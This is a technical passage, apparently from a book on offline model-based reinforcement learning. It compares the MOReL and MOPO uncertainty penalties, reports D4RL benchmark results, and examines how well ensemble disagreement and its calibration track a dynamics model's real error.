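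Even with a good estimator, the penalty has the same problem of scale as MOReL's theorem. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, the theoretical λ is 198. If the model's total variation error is 0.01 at every state-action pair, the penalty is 1.98 per step, almost twice the largest possible reward, and its discounted total over an endless episode is 198. MOReL's model-error term is also 198 in this setting.

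### One shortcut under both rules

A single decision illustrates the difference between the two methods. Let γ = 0.9. A safe policy stays in the known region and earns 1 per step, for a return of 10. A shortcut earns 0 on one unknown step and then, according to the model, 2 per step, for a return of 0.9 × 20 = 18.

| Rule | Value of the shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| no safeguard | 18 | shortcut |
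| MOReL, κ = 1 | −9 | safe policy |
| MOPO, penalty of 5 on the unknown step only | 13 | shortcut |
| MOPO, penalty of 1 on every step of the shortcut | 8 | safe policy |

In MOReL's pessimistic MDP, the unknown step leads to HALT, which gives a reward of −1 at every step from then on. (The theorem requires the per-step penalty, κ, to equal the largest reward, here 2, which would lower the value to −18.) Under MOPO, the shortcut has the higher value if a one-off penalty is below 8. If the model is uncertain at every step of the shortcut, the penalties add up, and the shortcut has the higher value only if each penalty is below 0.8.

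The limit of 8 is also correct, because the shortcut's real return is 18 − γG, which exceeds the safe policy's return of 10 exactly when γG is less than 8. If the state after the unknown step is really worth 12 instead of 20, γG is 7.2 and the shortcut still beats the safe policy, with a real return of 10.8. A penalty equal to γG would always produce the correct choice, whereas a halt doesn't account for the size of the error.

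With an admissible estimator, MOPO would also be safe here. Rewards in the example lie between 0 and 2, so no state is worth more than 20, and λ is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The policy takes the shortcut if the estimator puts the total variation error on the unknown step below 8/18, or about 0.44. In the worst case, the error is that large and the misplaced 44% of the probability goes to states worth nothing. The shortcut then returns 0.9 × 0.56 × 20, or about 10, which is no worse than the safe policy. MOReL's ideal detector would reject the shortcut at a much smaller error, because its tolerance α has to be far below 1 − γ, or 0.1, for its guarantee to be informative. For errors between 0.1 and 0.44, MOReL therefore rejects a shortcut that MOPO's bound shows to be worthwhile.

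That advantage disappears when the estimator is too low. If the unknown step actually ends in a fall with no further reward, γG is 18, and any penalty below 8 lets the policy take that step. A high predicted reward can also outweigh an otherwise sufficient penalty. Suppose a model error raises the predicted reward after the shortcut from 2 to 5 per step. The shortcut is then worth 45 in the model, and only a penalty of 35 or more would deter the policy. MOReL doesn't count predicted reward beyond the halt, so the same error does no harm there.

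A one-off penalty is particularly risky when the model's mistake leads back to states that the data cover well. If a robot would really fall but the model predicts a normal running posture, the estimated error is small from the second step on, although the rest of the rollout is fictional. In the same example with γ = 0.99, the fictional rewards can outweigh a one-off penalty of up to 98 because later rewards are discounted less. The theory compensates by making λ proportional to 1/(1 − γ), but a user who sets λ by trial and error may set it too low.

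MOReL's hard stop errs toward too much caution. If its detector raises a false alarm on the only route to a better region, it rules that region out, no matter how much reward the region offers. Yu and colleagues point out that a soft penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to a region where the model is reliable.

Some later methods combine the two rules. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, subtract λu at each step, add up the uncertainty along the rollout, and end the rollout with an extra penalty κ once the total passes a threshold. A rollout can therefore continue past one uncertain step, but not past a long run of them. They present their performance bound as tighter than MOReL's because it grows with 1/(1 − γ) rather than its square. However, one term in their bound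 is at least R_max/(1 − γ), half the range of possible returns, no matter how much data is available. The corresponding terms for MOReL and MOPO shrink to zero as the data come to cover the comparison policy and the error estimates fall.

### The penalty that MOPO actually uses

Nobody has an admissible estimator for a neural network's errors in an unfamiliar state. In the implementation, MOPO's penalty is the largest of the standard deviations σ_i that the networks in the ensemble predict for the next state and the reward:

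u(s, a) = max over i of ‖σ_i(s, a)‖

MOPO computes u from the networks' predicted standard deviations and doesn't use their mean predictions, which are what disagreement compares. In the previous chapter's example, four networks had a disagreement of 0.42, but u would be only 0.05 if each network predicted a standard deviation of 0.05. If all four networks instead predict a mean of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.5, disagreement is 0 and u is 0.5.

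Many descriptions of MOPO wrongly say that its penalty measures ensemble disagreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, states that MOPO-style methods typically estimate epistemic uncertainty this way. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) gives the correct formula and labels it "max aleatory", but elsewhere states that MOPO relies on disagreement. The confusion extends to code. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) describes the penalty in its unified algorithm as following MOPO, but the formula takes the standard deviation across the networks' predictions, which is a form of disagreement. Results that later papers report for MOPO may therefore come from a different penalty.

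The predicted standard deviation σ is supposed to capture randomness in the environment, but it can also carry information about model error because of how the networks are trained. For a prediction that misses by e, a network minimises log σ + e²/(2σ²), plus a constant. If similar inputs produce errors of a typical size, the best σ equals that size. D4RL's robots move deterministically, so as Benechehab and colleagues note, all of the error there is epistemic, and σ reflects how poorly the networks fit the data around a given point. Far from the data, σ is an extrapolation, like any other output.

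In a random environment, MOPO's penalty would also discourage actions whose outcomes vary by chance. If a robot's foot slips half the time on a wet patch, networks that have learned those odds still predict a large standard deviation, so the policy would learn to avoid the patch even if crossing it were worthwhile on average. Yu and colleagues intended their estimator to cover both this randomness and model error, but their theory calls for a penalty only on model error.

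Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimator u has no theoretical guarantee. Like disagreement, it stays low when all the networks confidently make the same mistake. Without an admissible estimator, the theoretical value of λ no longer applies, so they treat λ as a setting for the user to choose. It should be larger if u tends to underestimate the error and smaller if u tends to overestimate it.

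The rest of the implementation follows MBPO. Yu and colleagues train seven networks and keep the five with the lowest error on 1,000 held-out transitions. They update the policy with soft actor-critic on batches of 95% synthetic and 5% real data. Their D4RL rollouts last one or five steps, compared with up to 400 in MOReL.

### Does the choice of penalty matter?

Yu and colleagues compared their penalty with one based on disagreement, which they measured as the largest distance between one network's mean prediction and the ensemble average. They also tried using no penalty and, where the simulator allowed it, a penalty based on the model's true prediction error. Two of the tasks use D4RL's medium-replay data, and the other two, halfcheetah-jump and ant-angle, reward behaviour that the data don't contain. The table gives raw returns with standard deviations across seeds.

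| Penalty | HalfCheetah, medium-replay | Walker2d, medium-replay | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| predicted standard deviation | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| none | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| true model error | 6,984 ± 148 | not available | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |

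On the two D4RL tasks, the predicted standard deviation and disagreement gave almost the same returns. On the other two tasks, the predicted standard deviation scored 440 and 275 points higher. With six seeds each, both differences are about twice their standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The comparison also depends on λ, because the two quantities differ in typical size, so the same λ is stricter for one than for the other.

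The benefit of having some penalty is clearer, at least on tasks that require the policy to go beyond the data. Without one, the policy earned almost nothing on ant-angle, and its returns on halfcheetah-jump had a standard deviation of 5,625, so some runs must have gone well and others terribly. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, removing the penalty made no difference to the average return. Those data are varied and the robot's episodes never end early, so the policy had less opportunity to exploit the model's errors or was harmed less by them.

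Yu and colleagues tested the true model error as an upper limit on what a better estimator could achieve, but on halfcheetah-jump it did slightly worse than the predicted standard deviation. A more accurate error signal therefore doesn't always lead to a better policy, and a high return is weak evidence that a signal is accurate. Replacing the largest predicted standard deviation with the average changed the return little on halfcheetah-jump (4,166 against 4,141, with three seeds each).

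Later work has not settled which measure works best. Zhang and colleagues found little difference in performance between MOPO's and MOReL's measures, while *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) often got better results from a third measure, which combines the models' predicted spreads with the differences between their means. Benechehab and colleagues instead used a single model that predicts the components of the next state one after another, and penalised its predicted standard deviation. This led to much higher scores than their ensemble on three of four Hopper datasets.

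### How strong should the penalty be?

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, show what happens when λ is too small or too large. They trained a model on data from ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, as it followed speed commands, and used the model for 100-step rollouts. Their method adapts MOPO to a different policy-training algorithm and bases the penalty on disagreement, measured as the variance of five networks' mean predictions.

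With λ at 1, the robot walked. At 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model but failed outside it, where the robot collided with things or could not walk. At 2 or above, policies kept to states where the networks agreed, and the robot stood still or made small, useless movements. The researchers also trained a policy on about an hour of data from the physical robot and ran it on the hardware.

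*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reproduces this setup and finds the same trade-off. A stronger penalty narrows the gap between the reward in the model and the reward in a simulator, but also lowers the reward in the model. As with MOReL's threshold, someone who has only the dataset can measure only the reward in the model, which is highest with the penalty switched off.

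A soft penalty can be as restrictive as a hard stop, as the robot that stands still also shows. As λ grows, the task reward matters less, and the policy mainly minimises uncertainty. Li and colleagues prove a survival instinct for methods including MOPO and MOReL, so their warning about Hopper scores applies to both.

### The results of 2020

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on 12 D4RL datasets. The scores below date from 2020. The last column gives the best score among three methods without a dynamics model (soft actor-critic, BEAR and BRAC-v).

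| Dataset | MOPO | MBPO, no penalty | Imitation | Best without a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah random | 35.4 | 30.7 | 2.1 | 30.5 |
| Hopper random | 11.7 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 12.0 |
| Walker2d random | 13.6 | 8.6 | 9.8 | 6.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.3 | 28.3 | 36.1 | 45.5 |
| Hopper medium | 28.0 | 4.9 | 29.0 | 47.6 |
| Walker2d medium | 17.8 | 12.7 | 6.6 | 81.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 53.1 | 47.3 | 38.4 | 45.9 |
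| Hopper medium-replay | 67.5 | 49.8 | 11.8 | 10.8 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 39.0 | 22.2 | 11.3 | 25.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 63.3 | 9.7 | 35.8 | 51.7 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 23.7 | 56.0 | 111.9 | 4.0 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 44.6 | 7.6 | 6.4 | 66.6 |

MOPO had the highest score on 6 of the 12 datasets, including all three medium-replay datasets, and it beat unpenalised MBPO on 11. It did worst relative to other methods on the medium datasets. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in these datasets vary too little for a model to generalise. Their table shows MOPO ahead on only one of the three medium-expert datasets, although they describe it as the strongest method on most of them.

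MOPO's clearest failure is on Hopper medium-expert. Half of that dataset comes from an expert, and plain imitation scored 111.9, while MOPO scored 23.7 and did worse than the same method with no penalty. The theorem implies that MOPO should roughly match the policy behind the data if the model is accurate on that policy's states. The shortfall means either that an assumption failed (the estimator was not admissible, or training did not find the best policy) or that the penalty along the recorded behaviour was large enough to make the guarantee uninformative.

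Yu and colleagues designed MOPO to be able to leave the data, and it beat the best recorded episode on both tasks that required this. For halfcheetah-jump, they took data from a robot learning to run and relabelled the rewards to favour jumping. MOPO's policy reached a return of 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode under the new reward and 1,070 for the best method without a model. For ant-angle, the data came from a four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, and the new reward favoured running at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO reached 2,531, only modestly above the best recorded episode (2,312) and BRAC-v (2,333). In both tasks, Yu and colleagues generated rollouts with random actions instead of the policy's own because this worked better, so the results don't come from the standard algorithm.

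They then turned the target direction further away from the data.

| Target angle | Average recorded return | Best recorded return | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 867 | 2,312 | 2,531 |
| 45° | 1,106 | 3,169 | 2,571 |
| 60° | 847 | 1,954 | 841 |
| 90° | −902 | 839 | −503 |

At 60 degrees the policy was no better than the average recorded episode, and at 90 degrees it earned a negative return. The penalty lets a policy go somewhat beyond the data, but it cannot add information about dynamics that the data barely cover.

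MOPO also did reasonably well on a simulated HIV treatment task, in which the policy sets the doses of two drugs. Its average return of 13,485 was higher than BEAR's 11,709 but lower than both the best recorded episode and the 25,716 that an online algorithm reached.

All the D4RL scores benefit from tuning in the real environment. For each dataset, Yu and colleagues tried rollout lengths of 1 and 5 with λ of 1 and 5, and reported the combination with the best final performance. On two datasets they used other values of λ because those worked better. If four settings are equally good and their results differ only by chance, the best result overstates the true average by about one standard error. Jackson and colleagues argue more generally that a method with different settings for each task is in effect a different method for each task. MOPO's code also contains the environment's own rule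 for when an episode ends, which is another kind of outside help.

We can't tell from published scores whether a penalty works better than a halt. On the four Hopper datasets that both papers used, MOReL scored between 54 and 109 and MOPO between 12 and 68. But Benechehab and colleagues point out that MOReL used a later version of the datasets, added the robot's velocity to the state, and selected policies by their real returns, whereas MOPO's reported scores came from the policy at the last training iteration.

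Jackson and colleagues removed some of these differences by writing both methods in the same code and running them with five seeds on 15 D4RL datasets for the three robots. MOPO scored higher on 12 of the 15, averaging about 51 to MOReL's 34. Their version of MOReL is essentially their version of MOPO with an added halt, so it differs from the 2020 original in more than the code. On Hopper medium-expert, MOReL scored 77.0 (standard deviation 44.4) and MOPO 25.2 (standard deviation 47.2). MOPO's result is consistent with one run in five reaching expert level and the other four failing almost completely. Imitation scored 53.6 on this dataset, half of its 2020 score. Its average over all 15 datasets was slightly higher than MOPO's, mainly because of the three that contain only expert data.

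## How well does disagreement track the model's real error?

MOReL and MOPO both replace the model's true error with a number computed from the ensemble, and later papers often assume that this substitute works. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026), for instance, states that error far from the data is typically highly correlated with epistemic uncertainty. A researcher with a simulator can check this by resetting it to the model's starting state, applying the same action, and comparing the two next states. In most such tests, the signal ranks state-action pairs by error roughly correctly, but its size can be badly wrong.

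### Ranking and scale

The table shows the true error at four state-action pairs, along with two signals that a user might have in its place.

| Pair | True error | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

Both signals rank the pairs perfectly by error. Signal A is always a tenth of the error, so multiplying the penalty weight λ by ten corrects it. No λ corrects signal B. With λ = 1, the penalty is right for pair 1 but only 0.13 for pair 4, where the error is 4.0. Raising λ to 31 makes the penalty large enough for pair 4 but also raises it to 3.1 for pair 1. The penalty is then nearly the same everywhere, so it does little to steer the policy.

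A halt rule is less demanding because it only has to separate accurate pairs from inaccurate ones. Any threshold between 0.11 and 0.12 on signal B does this for the two accurate and two inaccurate pairs. However, a user who sees only the signal cannot tell that the error grows fivefold between those two values.

Most studies report two correlations between the signal and the true error. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, depends only on order, so it is 1 for both signals. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and it is still 0.88 for signal B. Multiplying the signal by a positive constant changes neither correlation, so neither measures scale. Coverage, the share of errors that fall within a given multiple of the signal, does measure it. If a signal is meant to be the standard deviation of a Gaussian error, about 68% of errors should be smaller in magnitude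 than the signal and about 95% smaller than twice the signal.

### Six penalties compared

The standard comparison is *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which Lu, Ball and colleagues computed six penalties from ensembles of the same kind. Below, P_i is the distribution that network i predicts, μ_i and σ_i are its mean and standard deviation, and μ̄ is the average of the means.

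| Penalty | Formula | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| largest predicted standard deviation | max over i of ‖σ_i‖ | MOPO |
| largest pairwise difference | max over i, j of ‖μ_i − μ_j‖ | MOReL |
| ensemble variance | average of (σ_i² + μ_i²) − μ̄² | general work on ensembles |
| ensemble standard deviation | square root of the ensemble variance | general work on ensembles |
| log-likelihood variance | variance over i of log P_i(s′), with s′ drawn from one network | LOMPO, a method for image data |
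| leave-one-out divergence | KL divergence between a random P_i and the other networks combined | M2AC, an online method |

The ensemble variance equals the average predicted variance plus the variance of the means, so it combines what MOPO measures with what MOReL measures. The KL divergence in the last row is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Lu and colleagues ran two tests on HalfCheetah and Hopper. In the transfer test, they trained the ensemble on one D4RL dataset and measured its errors on the same robot's other datasets, which different policies had collected. The second test used data from model exploitation. They trained policies in the model without a penalty, picked the five whose predicted returns most exceeded their real ones, and replayed those policies' model-generated steps in the real simulator. The table gives ρ and then r, averaged over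 datasets.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | HalfCheetah, exploitation | Hopper, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78, 0.55 | 0.71, 0.41 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.73, 0.48 |
| largest pairwise difference | 0.79, 0.62 | 0.77, 0.57 | 0.58, 0.52 | 0.75, 0.55 |
| ensemble standard deviation | 0.82, 0.64 | 0.79, 0.56 | 0.61, 0.52 | 0.79, 0.55 |
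| ensemble variance | 0.82, 0.67 | 0.79, 0.59 | 0.60, 0.49 | 0.77, 0.55 |
| log-likelihood variance | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.36, 0.12 | 0.04, 0.07 | 0.50, 0.16 |
| leave-one-out divergence | 0.03, 0.11 | 0.11, 0.08 | −0.02, 0.06 | 0.22, 0.10 |

The first four penalties perform similarly, with a small advantage for the two ensemble measures. For roughly bell-shaped data, a rank correlation of 0.8 means that the signal orders two random state-action pairs correctly about 80% of the time, and a correlation of 0.6 means about 71%. HalfCheetah's correlation falls from about 0.8 to about 0.6 when the data come from model exploitation, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

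The median error over 30,000 rollouts rises with the number of steps on nearly every dataset, but a single rollout typically has sudden spikes of error, after which the predictions can become accurate again. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested the penalties as spike detectors. When spikes were defined as the worst 10% of errors, a randomly chosen spike had a larger pairwise difference than a randomly chosen ordinary step 90% of the time. For the worst 1%, the figure was 93%. But because ordinary steps far outnumber spikes, the average precision for the worst 1% was only 0.26, so roughly three alarms in four were at steps outside the worst 1%.

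If the model's error spikes and then falls, halting the rollout at the spike discards later transitions that would have been accurate. Lu and colleagues suggest penalising the bad transitions and letting the rollout continue.

### What ensemble size and retuning change

A penalty that takes a maximum over the ensemble grows as networks are added. If the networks' predictions of a single number were independent Gaussian draws, the expected largest gap between them would be about 2.1 standard deviations for 4 networks and 3.5 for 15, so the same λ would be about 70% stricter with 15 networks even if the model's error had not changed. Lu and colleagues found that the ensemble standard deviation is much more stable as networks are added. They also found that the best number of networks varied with the robot, the dataset and the penalty, and that adding networks sometimes improved the rank correlation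 while lowering the linear one.

Ranking errors well is not enough. The ensemble variance and its square root, the standard deviation, rank errors almost identically, yet the variance never led to high scores on Hopper, while on HalfCheetah it gave significant gains over the standard deviation.

Lu and colleagues then retuned MOPO on 12 D4RL datasets. One version used the same settings on every dataset: ten networks, rollouts of 20 steps, the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, and a rule that adjusts λ to keep the average penalty near 1. Another version searched for the best penalty, λ, rollout length and ensemble size for each dataset.

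| Version | Average D4RL score |
|---|---|
| MOPO, original settings | 34.2 |
| one setting for all datasets | 49.0 |
| better of two settings for each dataset | 57.8 |
| separate search for each dataset | 65.2 |

The automatic rule corrects only the signal's average size. It was introduced with a new penalty and longer rollouts, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the rule. The settings selected in the separate searches ranged from 5 to 47 steps for rollout length and from 0.2 to 39 for λ, whereas the original search covered only 1 and 5 for both. The selected measure was an ensemble measure on nine datasets, MOPO's on three, and MOReL's on none.

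One of those three was Hopper medium-expert, MOPO's worst failure in the previous chapter. Its score rose from 24.9 to 105.8 with the same kind of penalty but with λ set to 39 and rollouts of 43 steps. The signal had been good enough on that dataset, but the original settings had not made use of it. The search took about 200 hours of computing per dataset and relied on returns from the real environment, so a user with only the data could not repeat it.

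### Is distance from the data a better signal?

The distance from a simulated transition to the nearest recorded one can replace disagreement as the signal. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, used the logarithm of this distance and compared it with the ensemble measures on 15 D4RL datasets. They trained policies without a penalty, ran them in the model for 100 steps, and replayed the results in the simulator. MOPO's and MOReL's measures had average rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.71 with the true error, similar to the earlier results, while the distance-based signal had 0.83.

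Most of the distance measure's advantage comes from including the predicted next state. On the six datasets where Qiao and colleagues tested this, the distance computed from the state and action alone averaged 0.63, below the roughly 0.70 of the ensemble measures. Adding the next state raised it to 0.83. The distance of a state and action from the data is thus a mediocre guide to error, which agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that a model can be accurate far from its data and wrong close to it. A predicted next state unlike any in the dataset is a better warning. When Qiao and colleagues used their signal in place of the usual one, MOPO's average score rose from 59.7 to 69.3, and that of an adapted MOReL from 72.2 to 80.3. However, their method has to search the whole dataset for each simulated transition, which gets slower as the dataset grows.

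The result may not carry over to models that work from camera images. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested models that predict compressed features of images. In a family of five such models, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, and 0.03 when they were random. Adding a term for distance from the training data slightly improved the ranking within that family. When Vakalis applied the combined score, unchanged, to two other types of model, it did slightly worse than disagreement alone on both (0.756 against 0.776, and 0.388 against 0.417). Distance alone did much worse (0.52 and 0.14).

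The random-action result is worrying because a halting rule has to work on actions unlike those in the data. The exploitation tests on D4RL show that the ranking doesn't always collapse on such actions, but those tests used states with a handful of physical coordinates, which are much easier to model than images.

### Right ranking, wrong scale

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, measured coverage as well as ranking. The study examined the published code and trained model of Li, Krause and Hutter, whose ANYmal D robot appeared in the previous chapter and whose paper now has the title *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (2025). The penalty there is the spread of five mean predictions. (The paper's formula is a variance, but the code computes a standard deviation, which the first author confirmed to Singh as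 the intended quantity.)

Singh divided ten 20-second test episodes into 20 trajectories of 400 steps. The model received the true states for the first 32 steps and then predicted the rest from its own output. Over 100 predicted steps, the spread had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the total error. But only 4.6% of the errors were smaller than the spread, whereas a correctly scaled standard deviation would exceed 68% of them.

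To reach 68%, Singh had to multiply the spread by 6.6 at the first step, by 31 over the first 100 steps, and by 42 over all 368. Suppose a user halts rollouts when the spread exceeds 0.1. At the first step, most errors at that spread would be below about 0.66. Over 100 steps the limit rises to 3.1, so a threshold set correctly for the first step would be almost five times too lenient. A penalty has the same problem, because λ can correct for a constant factor but not one that grows during the rollout.

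This growth comes partly from comparing accumulated error with a signal that MOPO uses only to penalize the error of the next step. After many steps, the model starts each prediction from a state that is already wrong. As Singh points out, a growing gap between spread and accumulated error therefore doesn't mean that the signal fails at its task. The factor of 6.6 at the first step is a fairer test, and a larger λ could compensate for it. But it would be misleading to treat the threshold as a limit on how far a rollout has strayed from reality.

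A rank correlation of 0.90 should also be compared with a baseline, because error and disagreement can both rise as a rollout continues, and the step count would then correlate with error too. Singh found that disagreement ranked the error better than the step count did at every horizon from 8 steps on. Disagreement also did better than the size of the model's predicted movement in a test on 70 shorter segments, but the comparison on whole trajectories was inconclusive under the linear measure Singh had chosen in advance.

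The study covers one robot with one gait. Nobody knows which data the published model was trained on, so its training data may have included the test episodes. Singh didn't train any policies, and the earlier experiments on this robot show that a useful λ exists, so it is unclear how much harm the wrong scale does in practice.

### Can calibration fix the scale?

The scale can also be wrong in the other direction. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl checked the scale of their ensemble and of the single autoregressive model from the previous chapter, which predicts one coordinate after another, by looking at where the true outcomes fell within the predicted distributions. A model is calibrated if 30% of outcomes fall below its predicted 30th percentile, and likewise for every other percentile. The table gives each model's largest departure from calibration on held-out Hopper data, so lower is better.

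| Dataset | Ensemble, 1 step | Autoregressive, 1 step | Ensemble, 10 steps | Autoregressive, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.217 | 0.134 | 0.190 | 0.377 |
| medium | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.143 | 0.112 |
| medium-replay | 0.190 | 0.065 | 0.115 | 0.141 |
| medium-expert | 0.227 | 0.059 | 0.108 | 0.160 |

When predicting one step ahead, the ensemble overestimates its error. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each network's predicted variance is about right on its own, and that combining the networks adds the differences between their means. Singh measured only those differences, and on that robot they were much smaller than the error. Adding the predicted standard deviations would hardly have helped, because in the published model they were far smaller than the differences. The two results are compatible, but they mean a user can't assume that an ensemble will overestimate its error.

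The autoregressive model was better calibrated at one step on all four datasets but worse calibrated at ten steps on three of them. It still produced the better policies in the previous chapter's comparison. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that this is because one-step errors are the ones that matter to an algorithm that learns from single transitions. The evidence comes from one robot and three seeds, so this explanation is tentative.

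Recent work often uses conformal prediction, which sets the scale from held-out data without assuming Gaussian errors. For example, a user could set aside 99 transitions, divide each one's true error by its disagreement, sort the ratios, and multiply all future disagreement by the 90th smallest ratio. The error of a new transition will then be no larger than the rescaled disagreement with probability at least 90%. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) applies such a method to the dynamics model of a robot planner. *UNIQ* (2026) applies one to value estimates in offline reinforcement learning, and observes that the size of ensemble spread depends on the task.

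The guarantee requires the new transition to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same source. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) warns that predictions over time easily violate this condition, and uses an adaptive version that keeps correcting the scale during operation. Offline training can't make these corrections, because it never observes the real outcome of a simulated step. It also violates the condition by favouring transitions with a high predicted reward and a low penalty, including some whose error the signal underestimates.

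Singh tried rescaling the spread under easier conditions, with recorded actions and no policy exploiting the model's errors. A separate factor for each horizon, computed from nine episodes and tested on the tenth, brought the share of errors within one standard deviation close to 68% at every horizon. But at 100 steps only 84% of errors were within two standard deviations, compared with 95% for a Gaussian. The large errors that a halt rule is meant to catch were therefore still more common than the rescaled spread implied. On episodes that the model had certainly not seen in training, the factors worked in only 72 of 180 individual checks.

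### Agreement on a wrong prediction

If four networks all predict 1.0 and the true value is 3.0, their disagreement is 0 and every prediction is off by 2. Rescaling the disagreement doesn't help, because any multiple of 0 is 0.

Network i's error is the sum of a part b that all the networks share and a part e_i of its own. The difference between two networks' predictions is e_i − e_j. The shared part cancels, so disagreement contains no information about it. *Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (2022) states that the members of an ensemble are not independent because, at the least, their training data are correlated. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the largest difference between networks a conservative indicator, but it is conservative only about the e_i. The shared part cancels however many networks there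 are. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains a pool of 100 on one dataset, and all 100 could still share an error.

Singh's measurements suggest how large the shared part can be. At the first step, the average squared error of the published robot model was 174 times what its spread accounted for. Its five networks are small output layers on one large common network, and they share 89% of their parameters. On held-out data, this ratio was 7.6 for Singh's own models with the same design and 2.6 for five fully separate networks, though both figures rest on only four trajectories. If everything the spread misses counts as shared error, about 60% of the squared error was common even to the separate networks. In a larger comparison over 100 steps, with 20 trajectories, separate networks also brought the spread about 1.8 times closer to the error but didn't close the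 gap.

Disagreement can fall during a rollout while the physical error grows, as in a 2026 result by Berger and colleagues that Vakalis cites. Qiao and colleagues' distance signal doesn't depend on agreement, so it can flag an error that all the models share if the predicted transition is unlike any in the data, but it can't flag a wrong prediction that resembles a recorded transition.

### Randomness counted as ignorance

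MOPO's penalty also penalizes the policy for randomness that the networks have learned correctly (see the previous chapter). The ensemble standard deviation, which did best in Lu and colleagues' comparison, does the same because it includes the predicted variances.

That comparison could not have exposed the problem, because D4RL's robots move deterministically, so its ranking of the penalties may not hold in an environment with random transitions. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still makes the mistake, using the largest predicted standard deviation and describing it as an effective measure of epistemic uncertainty.

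Singh tested a predicted standard deviation on artificial data with known noise. When the network was trained with the usual likelihood, its estimate averaged 98% of the true noise level. Basing a penalty on this estimate would have penalized the policy for random noise in the data. The published robot code instead trains this output on the squared error of a random sample from the prediction. For a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and an outcome y, that loss averages (μ − y)² + σ², which is smallest when σ is 0, however noisy the data are. On the artificial data, this loss made σ 22 times too small. The robot's penalty ignores σ, so the policy is unaffected, but a MOPO-style penalty built on this code would shrink towards zero everywhere.

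MOReL and the robotic world model penalise only the differences between the networks' mean predictions, which avoids penalising noise that the networks have learned. However, this penalty does not capture the shared errors described in the previous section, which a predicted standard deviation can partly reflect.

### Errors that add up

A model that misplaces a robot by 0.05 in the same direction at every step is off by 5 after 100 steps. If the networks differ by only 0.01 at each step, a halt rule based on one-step disagreement never stops the rollout when its threshold is above 0.01.

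How well disagreement tracks error depends partly on how the rollout treats the ensemble. The published robot code averages the five members' predictions and feeds the average back to all of them, which erases their differences after every step. Singh instead let each member continue from its own predictions, so that small differences could accumulate. On the published model, this closed about three quarters of the gap between spread and error over 100 steps, measured on a logarithmic scale, and raised coverage from 4.6% to 33%. The change is easy to make, but 33% is still less than half of 68%, and drift shared by all five members would still not show up as disagreement.

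Accumulated error matters most to methods that depend on the whole rollout, such as MOReL, whose rollouts run up to 400 steps. MOPO limits this error by using short rollouts. Zhang and colleagues address it more directly by adding up the uncertainty along the rollout, but if the one-step estimates are wrongly scaled, the sum is too.

### Coordinates with different units

Disagreement is usually a single distance computed over all the coordinates of the state, so the coordinates with the largest numerical differences dominate it. Suppose the networks typically differ by 0.01 radians on a joint's angle and by 1 radian per second on its speed, which gives a distance of almost exactly 1. If the difference in angle jumps to 0.5 radians, or 29 degrees, at a new state-action pair while the difference in speed stays the same, the distance rises only to 1.12 and could easily stay below a halting threshold.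 If the user first divides each coordinate's difference by its typical size, the same jump raises the distance from 1.4 to 50.

*Pixels to Proofs* has a more flexible remedy. It trains a separate network to predict the typical size of the errors in each direction and how they vary together, then uses conformal prediction to set the overall scale. The direction of an error can matter a great deal. In three image-based models of a running robot, Vakalis found that the overall predicted effect of an action pointed in nearly the right direction, but the component that determined the robot's speed was too large by a factor of about 2 and almost unrelated to the true effect. A distance over all features would have made these models look accurate. Weighting the coordinates properly requires knowing how much each affects the return, which depends on the value function.

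## Why do uncertainty penalties fail when the dynamics model is perfect?

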